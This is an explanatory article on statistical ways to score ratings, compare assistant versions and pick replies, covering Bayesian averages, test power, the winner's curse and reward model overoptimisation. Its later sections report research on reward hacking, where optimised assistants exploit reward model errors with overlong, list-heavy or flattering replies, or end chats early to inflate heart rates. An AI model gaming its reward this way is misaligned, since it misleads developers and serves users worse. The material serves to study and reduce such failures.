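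A prior worth ten ratings can be reasonable for thumbs but far too weak for rare reactions such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot. Suppose the usual rate is one heart per thousand replies, and a new style of reply gets 2 hearts in its first 300, or 0.67%. A prior worth ten replies would barely change that figure. A prior worth 5,000 replies would add 5 hearts, for a score of 7/5,300, or 0.13%. The right size for the prior depends on how much heart rates usually differ between styles of reply.

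### Star ratings

The same idea for stars is called a Bayesian average:

score = (m × C + sum of the item's stars)/(m + n)

Here C is the average rating across comparable items, and m is the number of ratings the prior counts as. If C is 3.9 and m is 10, an item with two five-star ratings gets a score of (39 + 10)/12 = 4.08, while one with 100 ratings averaging 4.6 gets (39 + 460)/110 = 4.54. *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design* (Ma, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) places IMDB's former rating system, which gave C a high weight, at one extreme and Uber, which used the plain average, at the other.

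Miller (2014), in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, extends the lower bound to stars. The method adds one rating at each star level and then calculates

score = M − z√((Q − M²)/(N + K + 1))

N is the number of real ratings, and K is the number of star levels. M is the average of the stars after the additions, and Q is the average of their squares. With two five-star ratings, M is 25/7 = 3.57 and Q is 15. At z = 1.65 the margin is 0.87, so the score is 2.70. If the item with 100 ratings has 70 fives, 20 fours and 10 threes, it scores 4.524 − 0.127 = 4.397, or about 4.40.

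The five added ratings average three stars, which is a low starting point on a site where most items get more than four. Jeremy Kun's *Bayesian Ranking for Rated Items* (2017) provides a short program that instead lets the developer choose how many ratings to add at each level and how much each level is worth. Choosing the worth of each level matters on an app like Chai, where the rare bad ratings seemed to be the most informative. A developer there could make one star count heavily against a reply and treat three and four stars as nearly equal.

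A star average also needs more ratings when raters disagree more. Miller calculates that a 95% interval half a star wide on a five-star scale requires about 38 ratings if everyone gives five stars, 117 if the ratings are spread evenly, and 240 if half the raters give one star and half give five.

### Setting the prior from comparable items

Empirical Bayes means estimating the prior from data on other items instead of choosing it by feel. The prior's average can be the average share of positive ratings among comparable items, and its strength depends on how much those items' true rates differ. The prior should be strong if the true rates are all close to 80%, because a new item's first few ratings then add little information, and weak if they range from 20% to 100%.

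Suppose a site has several hundred comparable items with 50 ratings each. On average 80% of an item's ratings are positive, and the variance of the items' shares is 0.0175. Some of that variance is sampling error, which would appear even if all the items were equally good. Averaging p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) over the items estimates this part, and here it comes to 0.0029. The remaining 0.0146 is the estimated variance of the true rates. A Beta distribution with mean μ and a total strength of a + b ratings has variance μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1), so

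a + b = μ(1 − μ)/variance − 1 = 0.16/0.0146 − 1 ≈ 10

These invented data therefore give the prior worth ten ratings at 80%. When items have very different numbers of ratings, developers usually use a program to find the values of a and b that make all the observed ratings most probable.

The difficult part is deciding which items are comparable. Meta found that hearts were concentrated in companionship and personal writing, so a prior averaged over all topics would start a new style of homework answer too high and a new style of role-play too low. EFAVDB suggests fitting the prior only to items with plenty of ratings. Those items' rates are more certain, but on a site that shows its best items first, they are mostly items that did well. The prior would then start a new item at the average score of successful ones.

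A prior with the right average can still be too strong. The table shows two new items after 20 ratings, in a market where the average item scores 80%.

| Newcomer's ratings | No prior | Prior worth 10 | Prior worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 positive | 95% | 90% | 82.5% |
| 10 of 20 positive | 50% | 60% | 75% |

The strongest prior leaves an excellent item and a poor one only 7.5 points apart. With no prior, one unlucky early rating can give a good item a very low score. Ma and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever every item collects ratings at the same pace. A stronger prior always reduces the variance of the scores, so equally good items get more similar treatment, but it never reduces the bias and usually increases it for items that differ from the average.

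They also simulated a market in which buyers favour items with better ratings, and set each item's quality from a video platform's viewing records. Moving from the plain average to a weak prior cut the differences in exposure between equally good items by 30%, but made the market about 10% worse at matching buyers to the best items. Luck still mattered a great deal under a prior fitted by empirical Bayes. Among the best quarter of items, those liked by all of their first four buyers were later chosen more than six times as often as those liked by only one. A prior a thousand times as strong removed the effect of luck, but also nearly stopped buyers from finding the better items. Because these were simulated buyers following a simple rule, the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

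### The dispute over the lower bound

Miller calls his earlier method "a hack" in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012). He writes that it works because people looking at a list of the best items want those least likely to be bad. He proposes that developers directly state how bad each kind of mistake is. If ranking an item too high is L times as bad as ranking it too low by the same amount, the best score is the point on the Beta distribution with a probability of 1/(1 + L) below it.

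To see why, suppose we raise an item's score slightly. If the true rate is below the score, which has probability F, the loss rises by L per unit. If the true rate is above the score, which has probability 1 − F, the loss falls by 1 per unit. The best score is where the expected rise and fall balance, L × F = 1 − F, so F = 1/(1 + L). Miller suggests L = 5. With a uniform prior, an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2 then scores 0.55, and one with 100 out of 101 scores 0.97.

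Someone who sorts items by the lower end of a 95% interval is acting roughly as if ranking an item too high were 39 times as bad as ranking it too low (L = 39), because about 2.5% of the probability lies below that end. Few developers would choose that ratio, though it might suit a list of recommended medicines.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, attacks the method from another side. It argues for the Beta mean with a prior fitted to each site, since a fixed formula ignores what the site already knows about its items. The post compares an item with 5 positive ratings out of 5 with one that has 40 out of 50:

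| Score | 5 of 5 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson lower bound, 95% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Beta mean, 2 ratings at 50% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Beta mean, 10 ratings at 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Beta mean, 10 ratings at 80% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The Wilson bound always ranks the second item above the new one. With the Beta mean, the order depends on how good the site's items usually are. If most are mediocre, five good ratings in a row are probably luck, but if many are excellent, the new item is probably excellent too.

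Some replies to the post defended the Wilson bound. One commenter had ranked sellers by both the Wilson bound and the lower end of an interval from a Beta distribution, and remembered no difference above 10%. But both scores are lower bounds, so their agreement doesn't help decide between a lower bound and a mean. A stronger objection is that a badly chosen prior could do much worse than Wilson's formula, which needs no prior.

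EFAVDB also points out that when all of an item's ratings are negative, its Wilson lower bound is exactly zero, whether it has one rating or a thousand. So a rival could send a new restaurant to the bottom of a list with a single vote. Under a uniform prior, the Beta mean is 0.33 after one negative rating and 0.001 after a thousand. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2011) prove in *How to Count Thumb-Ups and Thumb-Downs* that only scores of this kind, which add fixed starting votes, satisfy two axioms from economics. The proof is a reason to use such scores only for someone who accepts both axioms.

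The choice of score should depend on its purpose. If the aim is for the next user to like what they see, and showing a bad item does as much harm as leaving out a good one, the Beta mean is the right score, because it is the estimated probability that the user will like the item. A developer can also combine it with other probabilities in a ranking formula, which would make little sense with a lower bound. A lower bound is better when a bad item near the top does much more harm than a good item left out, as in a short list of recommended products. It is also a sensible fallback when a site has no comparable items for fitting a prior. Once every item has several hundred ratings, the plain average is usually good enough.

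A site can have practical reasons to prefer an even cruder score. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) explains why the site hesitated to replace net votes. Few questions had more than 30 answers, voting was light, and casting a downvote lowered the voter's reputation, so downvotes were probably rare. The site also worried that listing a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one would confuse users.

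All these scores depend on what counts as a rating. Miller notes that positive ratings per view may work better than positive ratings per vote, since many people who find something mediocre don't bother to rate it. But satisfied users may not rate it either, so a missing rating is still hard to interpret.

### Items that stay at the bottom

In the post that introduced Reddit's version of the Wilson bound (quoted on Stack Overflow), the cartoonist Randall Munroe argued that the system would quickly correct its mistakes. If a comment with few votes ranks too high, many people see it, and their votes bring it down.

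That argument works only for comments that rank too high. A good comment that ranks too low gets few readers, so it collects few votes and stays low. Suppose the top comment has 200 positive votes out of 250, for a lower bound of 0.75. A new comment with no negative votes needs at least 12 positive ones to overtake it. Even if 90% of readers would like the new comment, the chance that its first 12 votes are all positive is only 28%.

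Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) attributes the dominance of early comments on Reddit to this loop. In the blog minimaxir's (2016) data on 87 million comments from busy threads in 2015 and 2016, the top-voted comment was the first one posted in 17% of threads and one of the first five in 56%. The documentation of Lemmy, open-source forum software, cites this analysis as evidence that "nearly all" top comments are the first ones posted, and calls the Wilson sort inadequate because it ignores time.

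The figures don't support so strong a claim. In nearly half the threads, the top comment was posted after the first five. Early comments also have longer to gather votes under any ranking, and according to the analysis, Reddit's default order uses net votes with a penalty for age, not the Wilson bound. Single Lunch cites experiments that provide better evidence, because researchers changed a post's first vote independently of its quality or timing and found a large effect on its final score.

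The Beta mean reduces the problem because an unrated item starts at the average instead of near zero. But an average item may still be too far down the page for anyone to see. Learning about uncertain items requires showing them to users.

### Upper bounds and Thompson sampling

Choosing between the item that looks best and one that might be better is known as the bandit problem. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how always choosing the item with the highest estimate can fail. Suppose users like three items at true rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the system starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it happens to show the worst item first and the first two users like it, that item's estimate rises to 75%. The estimate then settles near 70%, still above the 50% estimates for the two better items, so the system may never show them.

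One remedy is to rank items by an upper confidence bound, which counts uncertainty in an item's favour. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of algorithms that learn as data arrive, describes a version that takes the bound from the upper part of each item's Beta distribution. In another example from Russo and colleagues, item A has 600 positive ratings out of 1,000, item B has 400 out of 1,000, and item C has 2 out of 5. The example uses a uniform prior and sets the upper bound at the 97.5th percentile of each item's distribution.

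| Item | Ratings | Beta mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| B | 400 of 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The system shows C next because C could plausibly be better than A. If C reaches 8 positive ratings out of 20, its upper bound falls to 0.62, and the system shows A instead. It does not show B in either case, because after 1,000 ratings B has almost no chance of being the best.

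Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, replaces the bound with a random draw. In each round, the system draws one plausible true rate from each item's Beta distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. If the draws are 0.59 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.72 for C, the system shows C. If the user likes C, its distribution changes from Beta(3, 4) to Beta(4, 4) for the next round, and its mean rises from 0.43 to 0.50. If the user dislikes C, the distribution becomes Beta(3, 5) and the mean falls to 0.38.

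A's draws are nearly always close to 0.6, so C wins about as often as its own draw exceeds 0.6. For Beta(3, 4) that probability is

0.4⁶ + 6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵ + 15 × 0.6² × 0.4⁴ = 0.18

The system therefore shows A in about 82% of rounds, C in 18% and B almost never. These are also the probabilities that each item is the best, given the prior and the ratings so far. A simpler method sets aside a fixed share of rounds for items picked at random, but it would keep showing B as often as C.

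Both methods need to record who saw an item as well as who rated it. If readers see a dull comment and scroll past without voting, its distribution stays wide and the system keeps promoting it. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* suggests counting votes per actual reader, so that each view without a vote lowers the estimate. Exploration also exposes some users to worse items to benefit later ones. That may be acceptable for comments or suggested lines of code, but a chat assistant shouldn't try out a doubtful answer about drug doses to see how users rate it.

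### Harms that have not happened yet

For rare harms, the cautious figure is the highest rate that the data can't rule out. If reviewers check 1,000 replies and find no dangerous advice, the observed rate and its simple standard error are both zero, but the true rate could still be higher.

If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent replies are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

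(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". After 1,000 clean replies the limit is about 0.3%, so the check cannot exclude a rate just below that. At that rate, an assistant that writes a million replies a day could still be giving dangerous advice in almost 3,000 of them.

| Clean replies checked | Upper 95% limit on the rate of harm |
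|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

One harmful reply in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. To show that a harm is rarer than one in a million, developers therefore need to check millions of replies or test the situations where the harm is most likely.

The rule is valid only if the reviewers recognise every harmful reply. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. User complaints are a much weaker check. If one harmed user in a hundred complains, then 1,000 replies without a complaint are compatible with a harm rate of nearly 30%. The replies must also be drawn at random from real use. Otherwise the limit can be badly wrong, however large the sample.

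A prior from earlier versions could make the limit look much better, but nearly all of the improvement would come from the old versions' data. If the last version gave dangerous advice once in 100,000 replies, a strong prior at that rate would make 1,000 clean replies from the new version look very reassuring, even though the new version may have learned from a different reward.

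## Comparing candidates and picking the best

Developers score versions of an assistant, or its replies, so they can choose between them. They may test a new version against the current one, launch the best of ten versions, or have the assistant draft several replies and show only the highest-scoring one. Choosing by score adds further error, because a candidate with a lucky score is more likely to win.

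### How large a test has to be

Suppose users give hearts to 0.1% of an assistant's replies, and a new version would raise that to 0.11%, a relative lift of 10%. If an A/B test collects n replies from each version, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 SE in either direction. Between two equally good versions, that happens in 5% of tests. The developers also want a good chance of detecting the lift if it is real, which statisticians call the power of the test. The measured difference varies around the true one with a standard deviation of one SE, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving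 for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

For hearts, the bracket is 0.0021 and the squared difference is 0.0001², so n is about 1.6 million replies per version. Detecting the same relative lift takes far fewer replies when the action is common.

| Base rate | Replies per version to detect a 10% lift |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (hearts) | 1.6 million |
| 1% | 163,000 |
| 20% (accepted code suggestions) | 6,500 |
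| 50% | 1,600 |

When the base rate is low, the number of replies needed per version, n, is roughly 16/(base rate × lift²), with a lift of 10% written as 0.1. Detecting a lift half as large therefore takes four times as many replies, and detecting a 5% lift in hearts would take 6.4 million per version.

### Meta's heart test, recalculated

Meta tested three versions on about a million prompts each, fewer than the 1.6 million above. With about a million prompts per version, a true lift of 10% would produce a significant result only about 59% of the time.

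Han and colleagues measured a heart rate of 0.1% for the baseline and 0.1097% for the moderate version. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.000999 + 0.001096)/1,000,000) = 0.0000458

or 0.0046 percentage points. The difference of 0.0097 points is 2.12 times as large. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in 3.4% of tests, so the p-value is 0.034, and the lower end of the 95% interval is only just above zero. The aggressive version's difference is 5.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about four times in a billion.

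These calculations still treat prompts from the same user as independent. To correct for that, suppose each user sends m prompts, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two prompts from the same user is r. The variance of the user's total number of hearts is then mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because each pair of prompts adds a covariance to the individual variances. Independent prompts would give mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

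design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With five prompts per user and a correlation of 0.1 (illustrative figures, not Meta's), the design effect is 1.4. The million prompts would then be as informative as 714,000 independent ones. The standard error would grow by a factor of √1.4 ≈ 1.18, the moderate version's difference would fall to 1.79 standard errors, and the p-value would rise to about 0.07. The interval for the lift would run from about −1% to 20%.

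A correlation of 0.1 would arise if one user in a hundred gave hearts to a tenth of the replies they received and nobody else ever gave one. That is plausible for a button that many users may not know about. The aggressive version's lift would remain statistically significant with a design effect of up to about 9.

Heavy users make the problem worse. If nine users send one prompt each and a tenth sends 41, the average is still five, but one person wrote most of the prompts. The formula should then use the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, which is 34 here, and the design effect becomes 4.3. A team with access to the logs can find the standard error without guessing any of these values. It can repeatedly draw whole users at random, with replacement, recompute the difference each time, and take the spread of the results as the standard error.

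Counting hearts per prompt can also mislead because a version can change how many prompts people send. Suppose a thousand baseline users send ten prompts each and leave ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. A thousand users of a version that says goodbye sooner send eight prompts each and also leave ten hearts in total. The rate rises 25%, to 0.125%, without any extra hearts. Meta's versions trained on hearts did ask fewer follow-up questions and say "bye" more often. The published rates are per prompt, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain arose this way. Hearts per assigned user would be a safer measure.

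### Looking at a test too often, or too early

A team that checks a running test every day, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, will get false positives in more than 5% of its tests. Even if both versions are equally good, the measured difference fluctuates as data arrive, and each look is another chance to find it more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8% for two looks, 14% for five, 17% for seven and 25% for twenty. The chance for seven looks is lower than the 30% for seven separate tests because the looks share data. A team that never stopped looking would eventually find a significant difference.

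Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For seven planned looks, a Pocock boundary requires 2.49 standard errors every time, which brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts at about 5.5 standard errors and falls to 2.06 at the last look, so the team rarely stops early but loses almost no statistical power by having looked. The moderate version's 2.12 standard errors would pass the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the last look but not the Pocock boundary.

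Some tests let a team check the results after every observation. Hu and Tang (2026) describe one called PACE in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, which treats the comparison as a series of bets. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and counts only the cases in which exactly one candidate succeeds. Each time, it bets half its money on the new candidate, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidates are equally good, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore accept the new candidate whenever the money reaches 20 and keep the false-positive rate to at most 5%, however often it checks.

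Staking half the money is too much when the improvement is small, though. Over many bets, the money tends to grow only if the new candidate wins more than 63% of the cases (because 1.5^0.63 × 0.5^0.37 is about 1). A version that drew 10% more hearts than the baseline would receive only 52% of the hearts in an equal split of traffic, so the team would almost certainly lose its stake. A bet of around 5% would suit that comparison better.

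A team can follow all these rules and still end a test too early to see the important effects. Meta ran seven-day tests of its character chatbots, according to *CharacterFlywheel*. A week covers each weekday once, but the retention measure that Han and colleagues related to hearts counts activity between the eighth and fourteenth day after a user's first day. A seven-day test ends before that period begins, even for users who joined on the first day of the test.

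People may also behave differently in the first week than later. A cheerful tone could earn extra hearts at first but annoy users by the third week, and dependence on an assistant may take months to develop. On Chai, a short test of conversation length would have favoured the reward model that did the least for thirty-day retention. To measure slower effects, developers have to keep a random group of users on the old version for longer.

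### The winner's curse

Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions. Each measured rate includes a random error with a standard deviation of one standard error, and the version with the luckiest error looks best. The chance that all ten errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. This chance is one half at x = 1.50, where Φ(x) = 0.933. The winner therefore looks more than 1.5 standard errors better than it is in half of such tests, and the average overstatement is 1.54 standard errors.

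| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

This overstatement is called the winner's curse. If users give a heart to 0.1% of responses and each version answers a million prompts, one standard error is 3.2% of that rate. The best of ten identical versions would then appear about 5% better than the average.

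If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let s² be the variance of their true rates and e² the variance of the sampling errors. The measured rates then have a variance of s² + e². If both true rates and errors follow bell curves, the share of a measured lead that is real, on average, is

shrinkage factor = s²/(s² + e²)

The team should multiply the winner's lead over the average candidate by this factor. It can estimate s² by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates, as it would when setting a prior from comparable items. If ten measured heart rates have a standard deviation of 4% of their average, their variance is 16. The sampling variance is 3.2², or about 10, which leaves 6 for real differences and gives a factor of 6/16, or about 0.38. A winner that measured 6% above average is then probably about 2.3% above it.

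Shrinkage doesn't change the order of candidates that have equal amounts of data, so the team would still launch the same version but expect less from it. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the choice of a version from the forecast of its score. If version A has a true score of 10 and version B a true score of 9, but their measured scores are 9.5 and 11, the team launches B, whose measured score is 2 points above its true one. Picking B over A loses 1 point of true score, which they call regret. Correcting B's score after the choice would improve the forecast but would not recover that point.

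Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every purpose. When the candidates were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts. It picks the winner using one part of the data, estimates the winner's score from the other part, and then swaps the parts. When the candidates differed a lot, the uncorrected score did best, since luck rarely decided the winner. Corrections also tend to make estimates noisier, so a team may no longer be able to tell whether a challenger beats a well-tuned current version.

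A significance threshold can produce the same curse with a single candidate. In a test of Meta's size, a measured lift below about 9% cannot be significant. If the true lift were 5%, about one test in five would reach significance, and the average measured lift in those tests would be 11%. The moderate version's measured lift of 9.7% is barely above the minimum. If Meta would have reported only a significant gain, the true lift is probably smaller than 9.7%.

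*CharacterFlywheel* reports that seven of eight new models improved on the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Each of these two figures is the best of eight results, and they may come from different models. The typical release gained less, and even the best ones probably gained somewhat less than the figures suggest. Picking the best results has less effect on the count of seven out of eight. Eight coin flips give seven or more heads only 3.5% of the time, so the releases as a group probably did raise engagement in the first week.

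Hu and Tang measured the curse in systems that improve their own instructions. A language model works on a task, such as sorting questions by type or solving school maths problems, sees some of its failures, and writes four new versions of its instructions. The system keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of test items, and repeats this up to twenty times on the same items. Hu and Tang then rescored the results on 600 separate items.

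The final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test items than on the separate ones when there were 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. In the runs where every candidate was also scored on the separate items, most rewrites after the first made the model worse. At 16 items, only 1% to 51% of a winner's lead over the average candidate was real. Estimating the shrinkage factor from the loop's own data brought the winners' mean lead to within 0.6 points of the real one, compared with 5 points without the correction.

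Reusing the same items also means that each new candidate has to beat the current version's score, which was partly luck. This may protect the system from bad changes, but it may also block good ones, and Hu and Tang could not isolate the effect. They tried stricter rules for accepting changes, including significance tests, but none reliably led to better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. The reported gain is easier to correct than the choice of version. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items not used in the selection removed the average bias in the gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for an A/B test is to run the winner against the old version again with new users.

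### Picking the highest-scored reply

The same problem arises within a single conversation when a reward model chooses the reply. Chai's app and Meta's training process both picked the highest-scored of four replies. A reply's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error, so the highest-scored reply tends to be better than average but also overrated. Unlike sampling noise, this error doesn't average out if the model scores the same reply again.

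Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the shrinkage factor carries over. If quality X and error Z are independent and follow bell curves, the real share of a reply's lead in score is

Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

When quality and scoring error vary equally, half of the highest-scored reply's lead over an average reply reflects better quality, on average. The table gives the expected lead in standard deviations of quality.

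| Replies to choose from | Lead in score | Lead in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

In this simple case, drawing more replies always helps, though the real gain is smaller than the gain in score. Gao and colleagues found that pursuing higher scores did harm beyond a certain point. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of replies. They then selected replies, or trained a model, to maximise the small models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Improving a proxy until the thing it stands for gets worse is called overoptimisation.

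They measured how far the optimised assistant had moved from its original behaviour with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For picking the best of n replies it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for 4 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed

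best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β governs how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. For the best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The team chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than guessing.

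The fall shows that the errors don't behave like random noise of a fixed size. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual replies. For instance, longer answers might be better among the training replies, so the reward model learns to favour length. A search through thousands of replies then finds extremely long ones, for which the pattern no longer holds.

Meta's assistant seems to have stayed on the rising part of the curve for hearts, since live hearts rose almost as much as its heart score. But the gold score in such experiments represents what raters would say, and benefit could start to fall much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

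They could not find a clean rule for how much more data help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{ln M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the original assistant. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M replies is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the ceiling by about 35%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a large reward model again supplying the preferences. It implies that developers with little data should stop optimising early, and that even a great deal more data would let them go only slightly further.

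### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their disagreements to help identify where to trust the scores less. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on identical data with different random starting points and orders of examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. The last method penalizes uncertainty, as does sorting items by a lower confidence bound.

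In this invented example, λ is 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste's team.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Confident off-topic answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Answer with a needless fond farewell | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

Ranking by the mean puts the off-topic answer above the plain one, and both cautious rules reverse that order. But all three rules put the farewell first, because every reward model overrates it in the same way.

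Coste and colleagues reported that the cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimisation when picking the best of up to 12,500 replies, even with 25% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. Overoptimisation remained when they used the plain mean with the wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original assistant prevented it. These tests used simulated preferences.

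Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They trained language models from scratch with five random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on replies produced by optimisation. Scores differed more between reward models built on different pretrained models, which made those models more useful in an ensemble. In one test, larger reward models picked the best summary of a Reddit post, and a still larger one compared their picks with the original assistant's summaries. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained model and 90% for an ensemble built on five. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score usually worked no better than using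 the mean alone.

Even the most varied ensembles shared some errors. After training on an ensemble's scores for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers that human raters had preferred. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual consistency produced short summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models trained on the same preferences can all extrapolate a weak pattern in the data the same way, far beyond the replies that raters saw, so that their agreement on a shared error looks like certainty.

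The design effect describes this too. If k reward models have equally large errors and the correlation between any two is r, the variance of the average error is the variance of a single model's error times

[1 + (k − 1)r]/k

If the errors of five models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to 0.6 times that of a single model, about the same reduction as averaging 1.7 independent models. With a hundred models, the factor is still slightly above 0.5. The spread of the scores reflects only the errors that differ between models, so it can fall to zero while the shared error remains large.

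Several papers of 2025 and 2026 have refined the scoring rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

adjusted reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is a model's score and β sets how cautious the formula is. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. For the off-topic answer in the example, β = 1 gives 0.54. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which explains why the variance rule can work. But five models give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%, so the size of the penalty depends partly on chance. Hahami and colleagues also stress that the variance helps only if it reflects how wrong the scores are.

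*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower confidence bound for each reply's reward from statistical theory and picks the reply with the highest bound. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains an assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

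In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unfamiliar a reply is instead of how much several models disagree about it. They train a small network on ordinary replies to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each one. If the network reproduces a new reply's representation badly, the reply is probably unlike those in the training data, so the method subtracts a penalty from the reply's score. They tested this on questions with known answers, choosing among up to 512 replies. Each table cell shows the best accuracy at any number of replies, followed by the accuracy at 512.

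| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall in school maths, the subject the network was trained on. In the other two tests, though, choosing the most ordinary reply and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the reward model with the penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding strange replies, which makes sense when ordinary ones are often correct. The penalty would do little against flattery or cheerfulness, which are not strange in a chat assistant.

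*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model more conservatively on stored data, so that it stays closer to its starting point, can worsen reward hacking when the model later learns from live rewards.

New ratings can correct errors that all the reward models share. If raters mark down the overlong answers that optimisation has produced, the next reward model can learn where the old pattern stops holding. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, and training a reward model on fresh feedback in each, would add βd ln k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same from round to round.

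## Errors that more data do not remove

New ratings can correct a reward model only if they are right on average. If satisfied users are more willing to rate than dissatisfied ones, every new batch overstates satisfaction, and a larger batch only makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

### Bias and chance error

Suppose half of an assistant's users are satisfied with it, but 55% of the ratings are positive because satisfied users rate more often. The gap between what a measurement gives on average and the truth is its bias, here 5 percentage points. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, combines bias with chance error:

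mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

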